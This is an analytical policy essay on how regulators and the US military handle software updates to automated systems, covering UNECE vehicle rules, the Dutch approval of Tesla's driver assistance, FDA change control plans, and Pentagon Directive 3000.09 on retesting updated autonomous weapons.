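The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) oversees vehicle regulations that the European Union and many other countries apply. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates, including those that a workshop installs by cable. It works in four steps:

1. The carmaker describes its software update management system, meaning its procedures for planning, testing, recording and delivering updates, and declares that it will maintain them. An approval authority audits the system and issues a certificate. According to slides by the Italian company Intecs Solutions (2021), the certificate lasts at most three years before the carmaker must renew it.
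2. The carmaker assigns an identification number, the RXSWIN, to the software that matters for an approval. The X stands for the regulation concerned, so the R171SWIN identifies software approved under Regulation 171. An inspector can use the number to check whether a car is running an approved version.
3. Before each update, the carmaker assesses whether it affects an existing approval. It does if the approval documents would need new entries, if the earlier test results no longer cover the changed car, or if the update alters a function in a way that affects the approval.
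4. If the approval is affected, the carmaker applies for an extension or a new approval. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, puts this step before the delivery of such an update to cars already on the road.

The carmaker must also record every update's purpose, the systems it may affect, and confirmation that it passed the company's own checks. An authority investigating a crash could use these records to learn what the engineers believed about an update when they released it. NHTSA had to demand much of that information from Tesla afterward.

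The carmaker carries out the third step, which determines how much outside checking an update gets, and even an honest company can get it wrong. For example, an engineer assessing the Waymo update that caused the school-bus violations might have concluded that the earlier school-bus tests still applied. The risk of a mistake is greater when the company retrains a neural network, since any of the network's behavior may change.

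Countries do not fully trust each other's audits. Several delegations to a UN working group opposed automatically accepting certificates issued in other countries, according to meeting records on the website GlobalAutoRegs.

### Reporting what happens on the road

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the rules for Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. The approval authority audits the maker's safety documents, and the system must pass tests on a track and on public roads. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, give warnings, and eventually stop if the driver does not respond. After approval, the maker must report crashes and send data to the authority at least once a year. These duties differ from those under NHTSA's crash-reporting order in ways that affect how well a regulator can judge a patch.

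| | UN Regulation 171 | NHTSA's order for Level 2 systems |
|---|---|---|
| How recently the system must have been on | Within 5 seconds of the crash | Within 30 seconds of the crash |
| Which crashes count | Someone needed medical help, or an air bag or similar device fired | Someone died or went to the hospital, an air bag fired, or the car struck a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user |
| Distance driven with the system on | In the yearly report | Not required |
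| Changes to the software | The yearly report must separate the data if a significant change affects them | The maker names the version but can ask NHTSA to keep it confidential |

Europe's five-second window for reporting crashes is weaker than NHTSA's 30-second window. NHTSA studied in detail 55 crashes in which the driver overrode Autosteer, and 12 of them happened five seconds or more after the driver switched it off. A maker might still have to report such crashes in Europe because the cruise control was on, but the 30-second window makes the duty to report clearer.

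The European rule is much stronger on the other two points. An authority that has distances and crash counts for each version can calculate crash rates before and after a patch. NHTSA could not do this for the Autopilot recall without a special request to Tesla. The makers send these reports to the authority, but the regulation does not require anyone to publish them.

The maker must also notify the authority of every modification to the approved type. The authority can accept the change, ask for more tests, or require a new approval. If a crash reveals a fault that needs correcting, the authority must tell its counterparts in the other countries that apply the regulation.

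### Tesla's application in the Netherlands

Tesla chose the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, to assess Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Europe. The system did not completely fit the existing rules, so Tesla combined Regulation 171 with an EU exemption for new technology. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom, applicants for this exemption must show at least the level of safety that the current rules provide.

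RDW and Tesla began a joint testing program around autumn 2024. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs of its own and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometers driven in Europe with FSD Supervised. It compared test vehicles with the system to recent Teslas without it, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

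Tesla did not have to provide anything like this before releasing the system in the United States. But if trained staff supervised the test vehicles, they probably watched the road more carefully than ordinary owners will after months of uneventful driving. 1.8 million kilometers of driving is also too little to measure how often rare, severe crashes occur.

RDW approved the system on April 10, 2026, for use in the Netherlands only. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep their eyes on the road and be able to take over immediately. The car warns inattentive drivers and temporarily disables the system if they remain inattentive. RDW also requires Tesla to report every month instead of every year.

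RDW said in its April announcement that strict driver monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. In its June explanation, it said only that the system was "at least as safe." The weaker claim is easier to defend and matches the legal test, which requires equivalent safety.

By then, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometers with the system available in the Netherlands, "without any relevant incidents," a phrase RDW did not define. This is mildly encouraging, but if such incidents happened once every 8 million kilometers, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 24 million. The record therefore cannot rule out incidents much rarer than that, and fatal crashes among ordinary drivers are far rarer. In November, RDW said it had still not needed to intervene over any relevant incident, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou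 intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Tesla asked for its safety file to stay sealed (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). A Reuters investigation concluded that the evidence was thinner than Tesla claims (The News International, 2026, *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*). RDW denied that Tesla had given it misleading data, and said that the law limits what it can disclose because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information. Advance approval gives the regulator far more evidence than NHTSA gets before a release, but the public still has to trust the regulator's assessment of it.

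### Objections from other countries

Other EU countries could recognize the Dutch approval but did not have to. Nearly a dozen, most of them small, have approved the system, and Italy is the most populous to begin a rollout, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. If the states vote against it, the existing national approvals lapse.

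The sharpest dispute was over a setting in the version RDW approved that let drivers exceed the speed limit by up to 50 percent. Vimal (2026) reports in *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* that in June the Swedish transport authority urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to speed. France objected to the speed setting and the driver monitoring, and later decided to run its own tests. Germany offered to support the system if Tesla cut the margin to 10 percent and changed the system's name.

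Tesla then asked RDW to approve these changes, and RDW did so in early November. Drivers can now add at most 10 percent to the speed limit, and the setting returns to zero each time the car starts. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW decided that the update would not harm how the system works or have unintended effects, so the original approval still applied and its documents did not need changing. It informed the nine other EU countries that had adopted its approval, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026).

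This was an easy case for the update rules because a lower speed limit only removes speeds that were previously allowed, and the old tests still cover the rest. An update that replaced the neural network would show much better how well the rules work, since RDW would have to decide how many of its 1,000 test runs to repeat.

The episode also shows that a second reviewer can push for stricter terms. RDW had accepted the 50 percent margin after 18 months of work, but countries that still had a vote pressed to reduce it. EASA's separate study of the 737 MAX similarly led to limits that the FAA had not imposed. On December 4, France announced that it would vote in favor at the meeting planned for December 15, while asking Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

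The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for road safety, thinks the process is still too weak. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it objected that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving across Europe because of one country's decision. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it added that the system seemed to go beyond even the planned expansion of Regulation 171. Norway also had reservations about that expansion, because more hands-off driving and more maneuvers started by the car would bring driver assistance close to automated driving.

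RDW warns that the European and US versions of the software differ and should not be compared directly. Its approval is therefore no evidence that the version NHTSA is investigating is safe. The American crashes do not prove that the European version is dangerous, but they are a reason to check it for the same weaknesses, because both versions depend on a driver who has little to do and must still stay alert.

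### Plans for changing AI medical devices

The FDA decides more in advance than a regulator that audits a company's procedures and leaves the company to judge each update. A medical device maker normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for AI software that the maker expects to retrain as new data arrive. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA authorize a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, so that the maker can carry out the changes in the plan without applying again.

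In guidance it finalized in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- **A description of the modifications.** The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make and says whether they will apply to every device or vary between hospitals.
- **A modification protocol.** This sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It includes the scores that a new version must reach.
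- **An impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Consider a hypothetical program that flags possible strokes on brain scans, which its maker wants to retrain for two more brands of scanner. The plan might require the new version to find at least 90 percent of strokes on each brand. If it finds 92 percent overall but only 84 percent on one of the new brands, the maker cannot release it under the plan. The maker also can't lower the pass mark after seeing the result, which it could do if it set its own standard for each update.

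A maker generally cannot use a plan to change what the device is for. Turning the stroke program from a tool that alerts a doctor into one that makes the diagnosis would require a new application. So would any change that the plan does not describe and that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA will not accept a vague promise to improve the model. Plans work best for routine retraining, where the maker knows what it wants to change and how to measure success. They help little with an unexpected fault, because the maker could not have described the repair in advance.

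### The cost of waiting

Advance approval delays useful software. Tesla was due to show in February 2026 that its system met the requirements, but approval came in April, and the EU vote has taken at least another eight months. Tesla had publicly aimed to offer the system across the EU by summer 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). If the system makes driving safer, as RDW believes it does when people use it correctly, it may have been able to prevent some crashes in Europe during the delay.

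Delay is a more serious objection when the update repairs a dangerous fault. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fault causes two crashes a month and reviewing the repair takes a month, so two crashes happen during the review. Suppose also that one repair in 20 introduces a new fault that would cause 60 crashes before anyone corrected it. Releasing repairs without review would then lead to an average of three crashes per repair. A review that catches every bad repair would prevent those three and be worth the wait. A review that catches only half of the bad repairs would prevent an average of 1.5 crashes, fewer than the two that happen during the delay. The case for advance approval therefore depends on how many bad repairs the review catches as well as how long it takes.

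Supporters can answer that most updates do not have to wait for approval. Under Regulation 156, a manufacturer can release an update that does not affect an existing approval once the manufacturer has completed its own checks. The FDA generally does not require a new application for a change that only strengthens a device's cybersecurity. RDW's November decision suggests that an authority can handle a narrow change quickly when it already knows the system.

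Supporters of approval before release can point out that a company can switch off a dangerous feature while it waits for approval of the repair. This argument is strong for driver assistance, because the owner can still drive the car. It is weaker for a stroke-detection program that a hospital has come to rely on, because doctors may miss more strokes during the weeks without it.

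## How the US military decides whether updated AI must be retested

The Pentagon buys American weapons, uses them and decides how much testing they need, both before they enter service and after each update. No outside agency can refuse a new version of their software the way the FDA can refuse a medical device maker's, or the way the Dutch vehicle regulator, RDW, could have refused Tesla's.

### Who does the regulator's job

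Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the main rules for weapons that choose their own targets. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find, track and rank them first.

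The directive divides the regulator's work among several parts of the department:

- The military service that owns the weapon tests it and watches for changes that call for new tests.
- The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sets standards for realistic trials, including trials after a change, and judges the results for the programs under the office's oversight.
- The Chief Digital and AI Office issues guidance on how to test AI in weapons.
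- Three senior officials approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three do so again before fielding.

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the closest thing the US military has to an independent examiner. Congress created the office in 1983, and its director reports to Congress every year as well as to the secretary of defense.

Two of the other officials responsible for checks also have orders to speed up fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees standards for developmental testing, the engineering tests that come before realistic trials. In the Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy memo, Hegseth also put that official in charge of the monthly board that removes barriers to fielding. He made the Chief Digital and AI Office responsible for the 30-day goal and for monthly reports on how fast projects deploy.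 If that office advises another month of testing, it worsens the figures its superiors use to judge it.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly these officials apply the rules. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). NHTSA, by contrast, publishes recall reports and the documents that open and close its investigations.

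### Testing before fielding

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through verification and validation, which check that the software meets its specification and that the specification suits the job, as well as developmental and operational testing. The tests must cover realistic conditions, an enemy who adapts, cyberattacks, and unexpected behavior when the parts work together. These requirements apply however the Defense Department buys the weapon.

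The senior review is a separate step for autonomous weapons. Some uses are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at incoming weapons and other equipment. For all other uses, reviewers must confirm before fielding that the weapon will complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break it off or request operator input. They must also confirm that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that its owner can detect when new data or surroundings could make it fail.

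The reviewers must also confirm that tests have shown engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. The directive therefore requires fast patching in addition to the other tests before a weapon is fielded, and does not reduce testing for weapons that can be patched quickly.

### Testing after an update

The directive requires something much like regression testing, though it does not use the term. After a weapon's initial operational testing, any further change must undergo "appropriate" tests to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features. Testers must use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible.

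They must also look for new operating states, which are the conditions the system can be in, such as searching for a target or attacking one. DOT&E can order tests of each new or revised state. If an update changes how the weapon moves from one state to another, the office may require the whole system to repeat operational testing.

An update needs a new senior review only if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures would differ "substantially" from those the reviewers approved. The table applies this rule to some hypothetical updates.

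| Update | New testing | New senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected navigation code for an autonomous drone | Yes | No, if the drone stays within its earlier approval |
| A retrained neural network that recognizes the same tanks | Yes | Only if the algorithms differ substantially |
| Software that lets the drone attack boats too | Yes | Yes, if the earlier approval did not extend to such targets |
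| New software for a supervised gun that defends a ship against missiles | Yes | No, because this use is exempt |
| A newer chatbot for staff who write supply plans | Not under this directive | Not under this directive |

The retrained network is the hardest case because any part of its behavior may change even though the drone's targets, mission and operating states stay the same. Officials must decide whether the algorithms differ "substantially" and how much testing is "appropriate," but the directive gives no threshold for either. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also notes the lack of specific protocols for testing AI. An FDA change plan, by contrast, sets the criteria for passing in advance.

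To show with 95 percent confidence that a retrained network picks the wrong kind of target less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. At 20 live trials a day, that takes five months. A simulator could run the same number in hours, but the results would be only as good as its imitation of smoke, damaged vehicles and enemy decoys. Testers on a 30-day cycle would therefore tend to rely more on simulation, and they would need live trials to learn how far to trust it.

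The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. Software that recommends targets to a human might therefore escape its testing rules if the department treats the software as separate from the weapon. To close this gap, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would matter for updates, because a newer model could change which targets a commander sees without anyone altering the missile.

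### Waivers and the overdue revision

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review at the request of one of the reviewing officials. The waiver covers the review and its criteria but not the separate section on testing, so a weapon fielded under a waiver should still be tested, as should its updates.

The January memo may have weakened that protection. The barrier-removal board can waive any requirement not set by statute. That may include the directive's testing rules, which are department policy, although Hegseth did not mention them. The board cannot waive the law that requires major weapons programs to complete initial operational testing before full-rate production. Congress could prevent the board from waiving other tests by writing them into law. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S.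 Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

As of March 2026, the latest version of the directive was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On June 5, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline passed on September 3, but as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

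Trump's memorandum gives the authors of the revision two aims that can conflict. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Two of its other provisions bear directly on updates:

- No company may be able to "materially modify" an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier could not send out a significant update on its own authority, as Tesla does. But an official could approve an update without having anyone test it.
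- Within 120 days, the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI, including methods for sustaining high-security systems after they enter service. If those methods match kinds of change to kinds of test, they could supply the thresholds that Directive 3000.09 lacks.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected a week later that 90 days might not be enough to analyze how the changes would affect American troops. He asked Hegseth what would limit the danger if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He was also concerned that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or friendly troops, so that the host country would restrict or end American use of its bases. That risk has no close parallel in the Tesla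 or Boeing cases.

Commentators disagree about whether the existing directive is a barrier. A former official whose Pentagon office drafted the 2023 version wrote in War on the Rocks that many people inside the department had wrongly believed the 2012 original prohibited autonomous weapons. If that misreading is the main obstacle, explaining the directive more clearly would speed up fielding without reducing testing. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

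### The rules that favor frequent updates

Several other rules encourage the department to change its software often. In 2020 the Pentagon set up the software acquisition pathway, a purchasing route for programs that consist mainly of software. A program on this route must have a first usable version ready within about a year of first spending money, then deliver new capability at least once a year. In March 2025 Hegseth made the pathway the preferred route for software, including software in weapons.

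Frequent delivery can improve testing. Users see each small change early, and if something breaks, engineers have fewer changes to search through. This works only if testers can keep pace. Directive 3000.09's testing rules still apply to autonomous weapons bought this way.

The second rule concerns cybersecurity. Before a military computer system may run on a network, an official must grant an authorization to operate, traditionally after reviewing the system's security at one point in time. With a continuous authorization, the official instead approves the development team's process. The team must constantly monitor its security controls, actively defend the system, and build the software through a secure, largely automated pipeline. It can then release updates without seeking a new authorization each time.

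A continuous authorization can still let a bad update through, as can the European audit of a carmaker's update process. It also covers only cybersecurity, so a drone's new software can be very hard to hack and still mistake an ambulance for a truck.

Hegseth's January memo goes further than either rule by ranking the risks. Under the heading "Speed Wins," he told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. He also ordered program managers to design AI systems with components that can be replaced at the speed of the commercial market.

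The memo's measures of success follow the same priority. The Chief Digital and AI Office must track the projects' speed, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and the last two will largely decide which projects get money. Hegseth did not ask for a count of errors, failed tests or updates withdrawn after release. Tracking mission effect might reveal a model that fails badly, but it is less likely to reveal one that is popular and occasionally wrong about something important.

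The number of software changes may also grow. Pentagon guidance on AI-assisted software development, called "Accelerated Mission Software," took effect on September 8, 2026, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). If AI lets programmers write code faster, untested changes will accumulate unless testers also adopt faster methods.

### Cuts at the test office

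On May 28, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. The department said the office did redundant work that the law did not require. The department expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

There is a case for removing duplicate reviews, since the services run most of the tests and a second team that only repeats their paperwork adds delay without finding faults. But Directive 3000.09 relies on DOT&E for decisions that nobody else is assigned to make, such as when a changed weapon needs new trials of the whole system. With half the staff, the office can examine fewer updates or spend less time on each. Testers in the services could run more trials, but they work for the organizations that want the weapon. The cut also seems at odds with the department's promise, six months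 later, to hire more testers.

The office had only recently given the services detailed guidance on AI. In December 2024 it issued a manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, one of a set of new testing manuals. The military needs people who can tell whether a program has followed such guidance, especially for neural networks, because testers cannot read the code to see what an update changed.

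A defense ministry can keep the people who check equipment further from the people who buy it, as Britain's has done for aircraft. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an inquiry severely criticized how the ministry and its contractors had managed the aircraft's safety. In 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates military aircraft separately from the people who buy and fly them. The authority must approve major design changes, including software changes that affect airworthiness. It covers only aviation, so it does not decide when a new AI model for choosing targets needs new trials.

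Allied policies on AI focus more on human control than on retesting. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, contrasts the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" with the wording US partners use. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for testing throughout a system's life. The Pentagon's principle of reliability, which Directive 3000.09 repeats, is almost identical. Neither specifies which updates need which tests.

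### The F-35 jets that waited for their software

The F-35 fighter is an example of the military building hardware and expecting the software to follow. Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) gives the aircraft a new central processor, more memory and a new cockpit display. Block 4, a larger set of new weapons and sensor functions, depends on TR-3, though the upgrade does not make the F-35 an AI weapon.

Lockheed Martin began producing jets with the new hardware before their software was stable. The Pentagon stopped accepting them in July 2023, and the company parked finished aircraft for a year. In July 2024 the Pentagon resumed deliveries with a "truncated" version of the software that was good enough for training but not for combat. The Pentagon initially withheld about $5 million in payment per jet.

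The GAO reported in September 2025 that all 110 F-35s Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days the year before. Although the department had cut back the Block 4 plans, the GAO still expected the work to finish at least five years later than first planned and to cost over $6 billion more. It also found that the program had paid Lockheed hundreds of millions of dollars in incentive fees while deliveries were getting later.

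In its annual report for fiscal year 2024, DOT&E found no improvement in how well the program met its schedule and performance goals for developing and testing software. Deliveries did recover, and Lockheed handed over a record 191 jets in 2025, many of them from the backlog, but a delivered jet still needs working software before it can fight.

Accepting the incomplete jets was defensible. Pilots and mechanics could start training, and the Pentagon knew what was missing and limited how it used the aircraft, much as Waymo kept its cars off freeways. The earlier decision to build the jets before the software was ready was much more costly. The software came late, as Boeing's MCAS fix had. Once dozens of aircraft are waiting on the ground, each extra month of testing costs more, which increases the pressure to accept whatever software exists.

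Pilots could notice TR-3's faults because the software crashed or lacked functions. An updated AI model can run smoothly and give plausible answers while making new mistakes, so a commander might not know that the aircraft or drone should still be used only for training.

### The case for speed and the reply to it

The department argues for speed because delay, like an untested weapon, can endanger troops. In a war with drones, an enemy can change radio frequencies, decoys and tactics within weeks. A defense that worked last month may miss the next attack, and soldiers may die before testing is finished. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

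This is a strong argument for an update that counters a known threat. If a counter-drone gun already fails against a new enemy drone, a partly tested fix may save lives, provided it does not make the gun more likely to fire at friendly aircraft. The argument is much weaker for the 30-day goal, because the 30 days start when a company releases a model, not when troops report a problem. If the old model works well, there is no urgent fault to justify risking new errors.

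Critics such as Gallego reply that haste can help the enemy. An opponent can study a fielded system for inputs that fool it, and a new model may have weaknesses the old one lacked. Losing a base because of a mistaken attack would also slow operations far more than another month of tests. Supporters of speed can answer that old software has weaknesses too, and that the enemy has had longer to find them. Testing both versions against deliberate deception would help show which is safer, and both Directive 3000.09 and Trump's memorandum call for tests of that general kind.

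The department is creating Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. The command is meant to reach its first level of readiness by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its planners want "service-like authorities" and intend to discuss purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December 2026. If Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate the authority he already has, according to their November 30 memo. The command could then buy autonomous weapons, update them and use them in combat. Directive 3000.09 makes the military services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies responsible for retesting changed weapons, so the directive's overdue revision would have to establish who tests for the new command.

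## Which conditions of civilian patching hold for military AI

Civilian regulators could let companies repair automation already in use partly because of conditions outside the software. People independent of the maker learned about the failures. Cars and airliners were used enough to show, eventually, whether a patch had helped. While engineers worked on a fix, someone could take the product out of service, or a human could take over from it. Nobody was studying the patch to find a way to defeat it.

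Armed forces have some of these advantages in peacetime, but in war they can lose several at once.

| Condition | In peacetime | In war |
|---|---|---|
| Someone independent learns of failures | Partly, through accident investigations and reports to Congress | Rarely |
| Enough use accumulates to measure a patch's effect | For systems in routine use, such as navigation | For cheap drones and for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, but not for rare events such as missile attacks |
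| Someone can stop use during the repair | Usually | Only if another weapon can do the job |
| A human can take over | For slow tasks, if crews train for it | For slow tasks, with more mistakes under stress |
| Nobody adapts to exploit the patch | Mostly, though rivals watch exercises | No |

### Who hears about a failure

NHTSA learned of Autopilot crashes from owners and from reports Tesla had to file. After the Lion Air crash, Indonesian investigators shared flight data with the FAA within a week. Defense ministries have much more freedom to keep their failures secret.

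Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, studied self-driving cars for lessons about weapons because armed forces do not openly share similar problems. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (Cummings, 2026), she sorts self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 into four groups. Half involved possible false detections, in which the car braked hard for an obstacle that was not there and another vehicle hit it from behind. Another 33 percent followed unexpected actions by other people, 10 percent came from missed detections, and 7 percent from bad plans.

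According to Cummings, the developers had anticipated only the missed detections and the bad plans, so about five in six crashes were of kinds they had not expected. She inferred the cause of the crashes in her largest group, and the inference could be wrong in some cases, since a car that brakes abruptly for a real obstacle can also be hit from behind. But outsiders could find the pattern and debate it because companies had to report their crashes.

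Peacetime accidents in the armed forces leave evidence. A crash on a training flight leaves wreckage and often a surviving crew, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, reports to Congress every year. But it may take more to cause alarm than in civil aviation. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, notes that accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 US service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all military deaths. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021), he writes that senior officials take notice when many accidents happen close together.

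In war, a failure may produce no report. An attack drone that hits the wrong truck destroys its own sensors along with it, and anyone who knows the truck was the wrong target may be dead or on the other side of the front. A drone that sends back video until impact leaves a better record, but the people who review the video usually belong to the force that launched the drone.

### What 300 successful trials prove

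Suppose a weapon completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the weapon fails less than about once in 100 uses. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n.

Then the engineers release a patch. The 300 trials tested the old version, and they apply to the new one only as far as the patch did not change the weapon's behavior. If testers repeat just 30 trials and see no failures, those trials alone show only that the failure rate is below about 10 percent. Adding the old trials to reach 330 would assume that the patch introduced no new fault, which is what the testers are trying to find out.

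Some of the test evidence from before a patch may still be usable. If the patch corrects a display and analysis shows that the change cannot affect the targeting code, repeating every targeting trial would waste time. But the old trials provide little evidence of how well the weapon recognizes targets after a patch that changes how it does so.

The trials also have to be independent and realistic. Three hundred runs over the same range in the same week's weather provide less evidence than 300 runs in varied conditions, and if a simulator contains a wrong assumption, all 300 simulated runs can share the error.

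Civilian products such as Waymo's cars are eventually used enough to overcome the problem of small samples, but some weapons rarely face the event they were built for. In the first 30 days of combat in Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defense batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks that they might have been expected to counter, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Even a perfect record against nine missiles would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate was below about 28 percent. A patch that cut the rate from 10 percent to 5 percent would make too small a difference to detect in a sample of this size.

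The same batteries had far more chances to make the opposite mistake, because friendly forces flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties in those 30 days. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft during the campaign, roughly one for every 20,000 sorties, killing three people. If each test pass by a friendly aircraft carried the same risk, 300 passes would have had about a 1.5 percent chance of revealing the problem, and testers would have needed more than 60,000 passes for a 95 percent chance. The real risk per aircraft in view of a battery was higher, since many sorties never came near one, but a few hundred trials could still easily have failed to reveal the problem.

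War can therefore produce data on common events quickly, but people die when something goes wrong. Cheap drones are the best example, since armies use them in large numbers and can compare versions within weeks. Nuclear warning systems are at the other extreme, because nobody has data on what a surprise attack looks like, as Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast.

Scharre also points out that a driving system has a clear measure of success, which is avoiding accidents. Software that distinguishes rifles from rakes has one too, and engineers could test it on thousands of pictures. But whether the person holding the rifle is an enemy fighter depends on context, such as whether local civilians carry guns to protect themselves from bandits, and observers may disagree about the answer even after the strike. If they can't agree on what counts as a failure, using the system more won't produce a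 failure rate.

### Stopping use during the repair

The FAA could ground the 737 MAX because airlines had other aircraft and passengers could travel later. A military service can usually ground a system in peacetime too. Grounding a drone for six months disrupts training and leaves a gap if war breaks out, but commanders can plan around it.

In war, whether a commander can stop using a suspect system depends on whether there is a substitute. A commander who distrusts the new software on one kind of attack drone may be able to use artillery instead. But a city's only missile defense has to stay on during a raid, even if its operators know about a fault, unless the fault is so bad that having no defense would be safer.

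Scharre compares combat with stock markets, where trading programs can make prices crash within minutes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers," rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. These rules work because the regulator has authority over every trader. No one has that authority over two opposing armies, so a military that switches off its own weapons to repair them cannot make the other side wait.

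An enemy can jam the link to a weapon, so a finished patch or an order to stop may not reach it. A patch that does arrive can't undo an earlier strike on the wrong people.

### Whether a human can take over

While Boeing worked on a fix for MCAS, the FAA relied on pilots to counter the fault, and the second crash showed that the agency had badly overestimated their ability to do so. Writers on military automation have long grouped such cases together. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* (2017) described one problem in Patriot missiles, Tesla cars and Airbus jets: a person who has been watching a machine suddenly has to control it. After the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, an Army general described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic."

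Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compared the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system. Both can find, track and fire at incoming threats without human input, but the two services used them differently. Army guidance made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, and training relied on rote drills. In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which left the decision to fire with the operator, but the operator had learned to trust the system and confirmed the attack on the wrong target.

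The Navy had several trained sailors help identify each contact and taught them that the equipment could be wrong. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes nevertheless shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

A force that responds to the Patriot shootdowns by telling operators to trust the software less may cause errors like the one on the Vincennes. The right level of trust also changes with each patch. An operator who has spent months learning where the old version tends to fail must learn again. Kahn and colleagues note that Tesla drivers get new functions with written notes but no test.

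Human takeover is most credible when people have hours to decide, as when planners check proposed targets against other intelligence, and least credible against missiles that arrive within seconds. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that human supervision of autonomous weapons turns into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions, because people defer to the machine and have too little time. The Patriot record supports this argument for fast engagements but is weaker evidence about slow ones.

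### An enemy who studies the patch

Fog does not change in response to improvements in Tesla's fog detection. Some civilian users do adapt, such as the drivers who learned when to touch the wheel to pass Autopilot's attention checks, but they are not trying to make the car crash.

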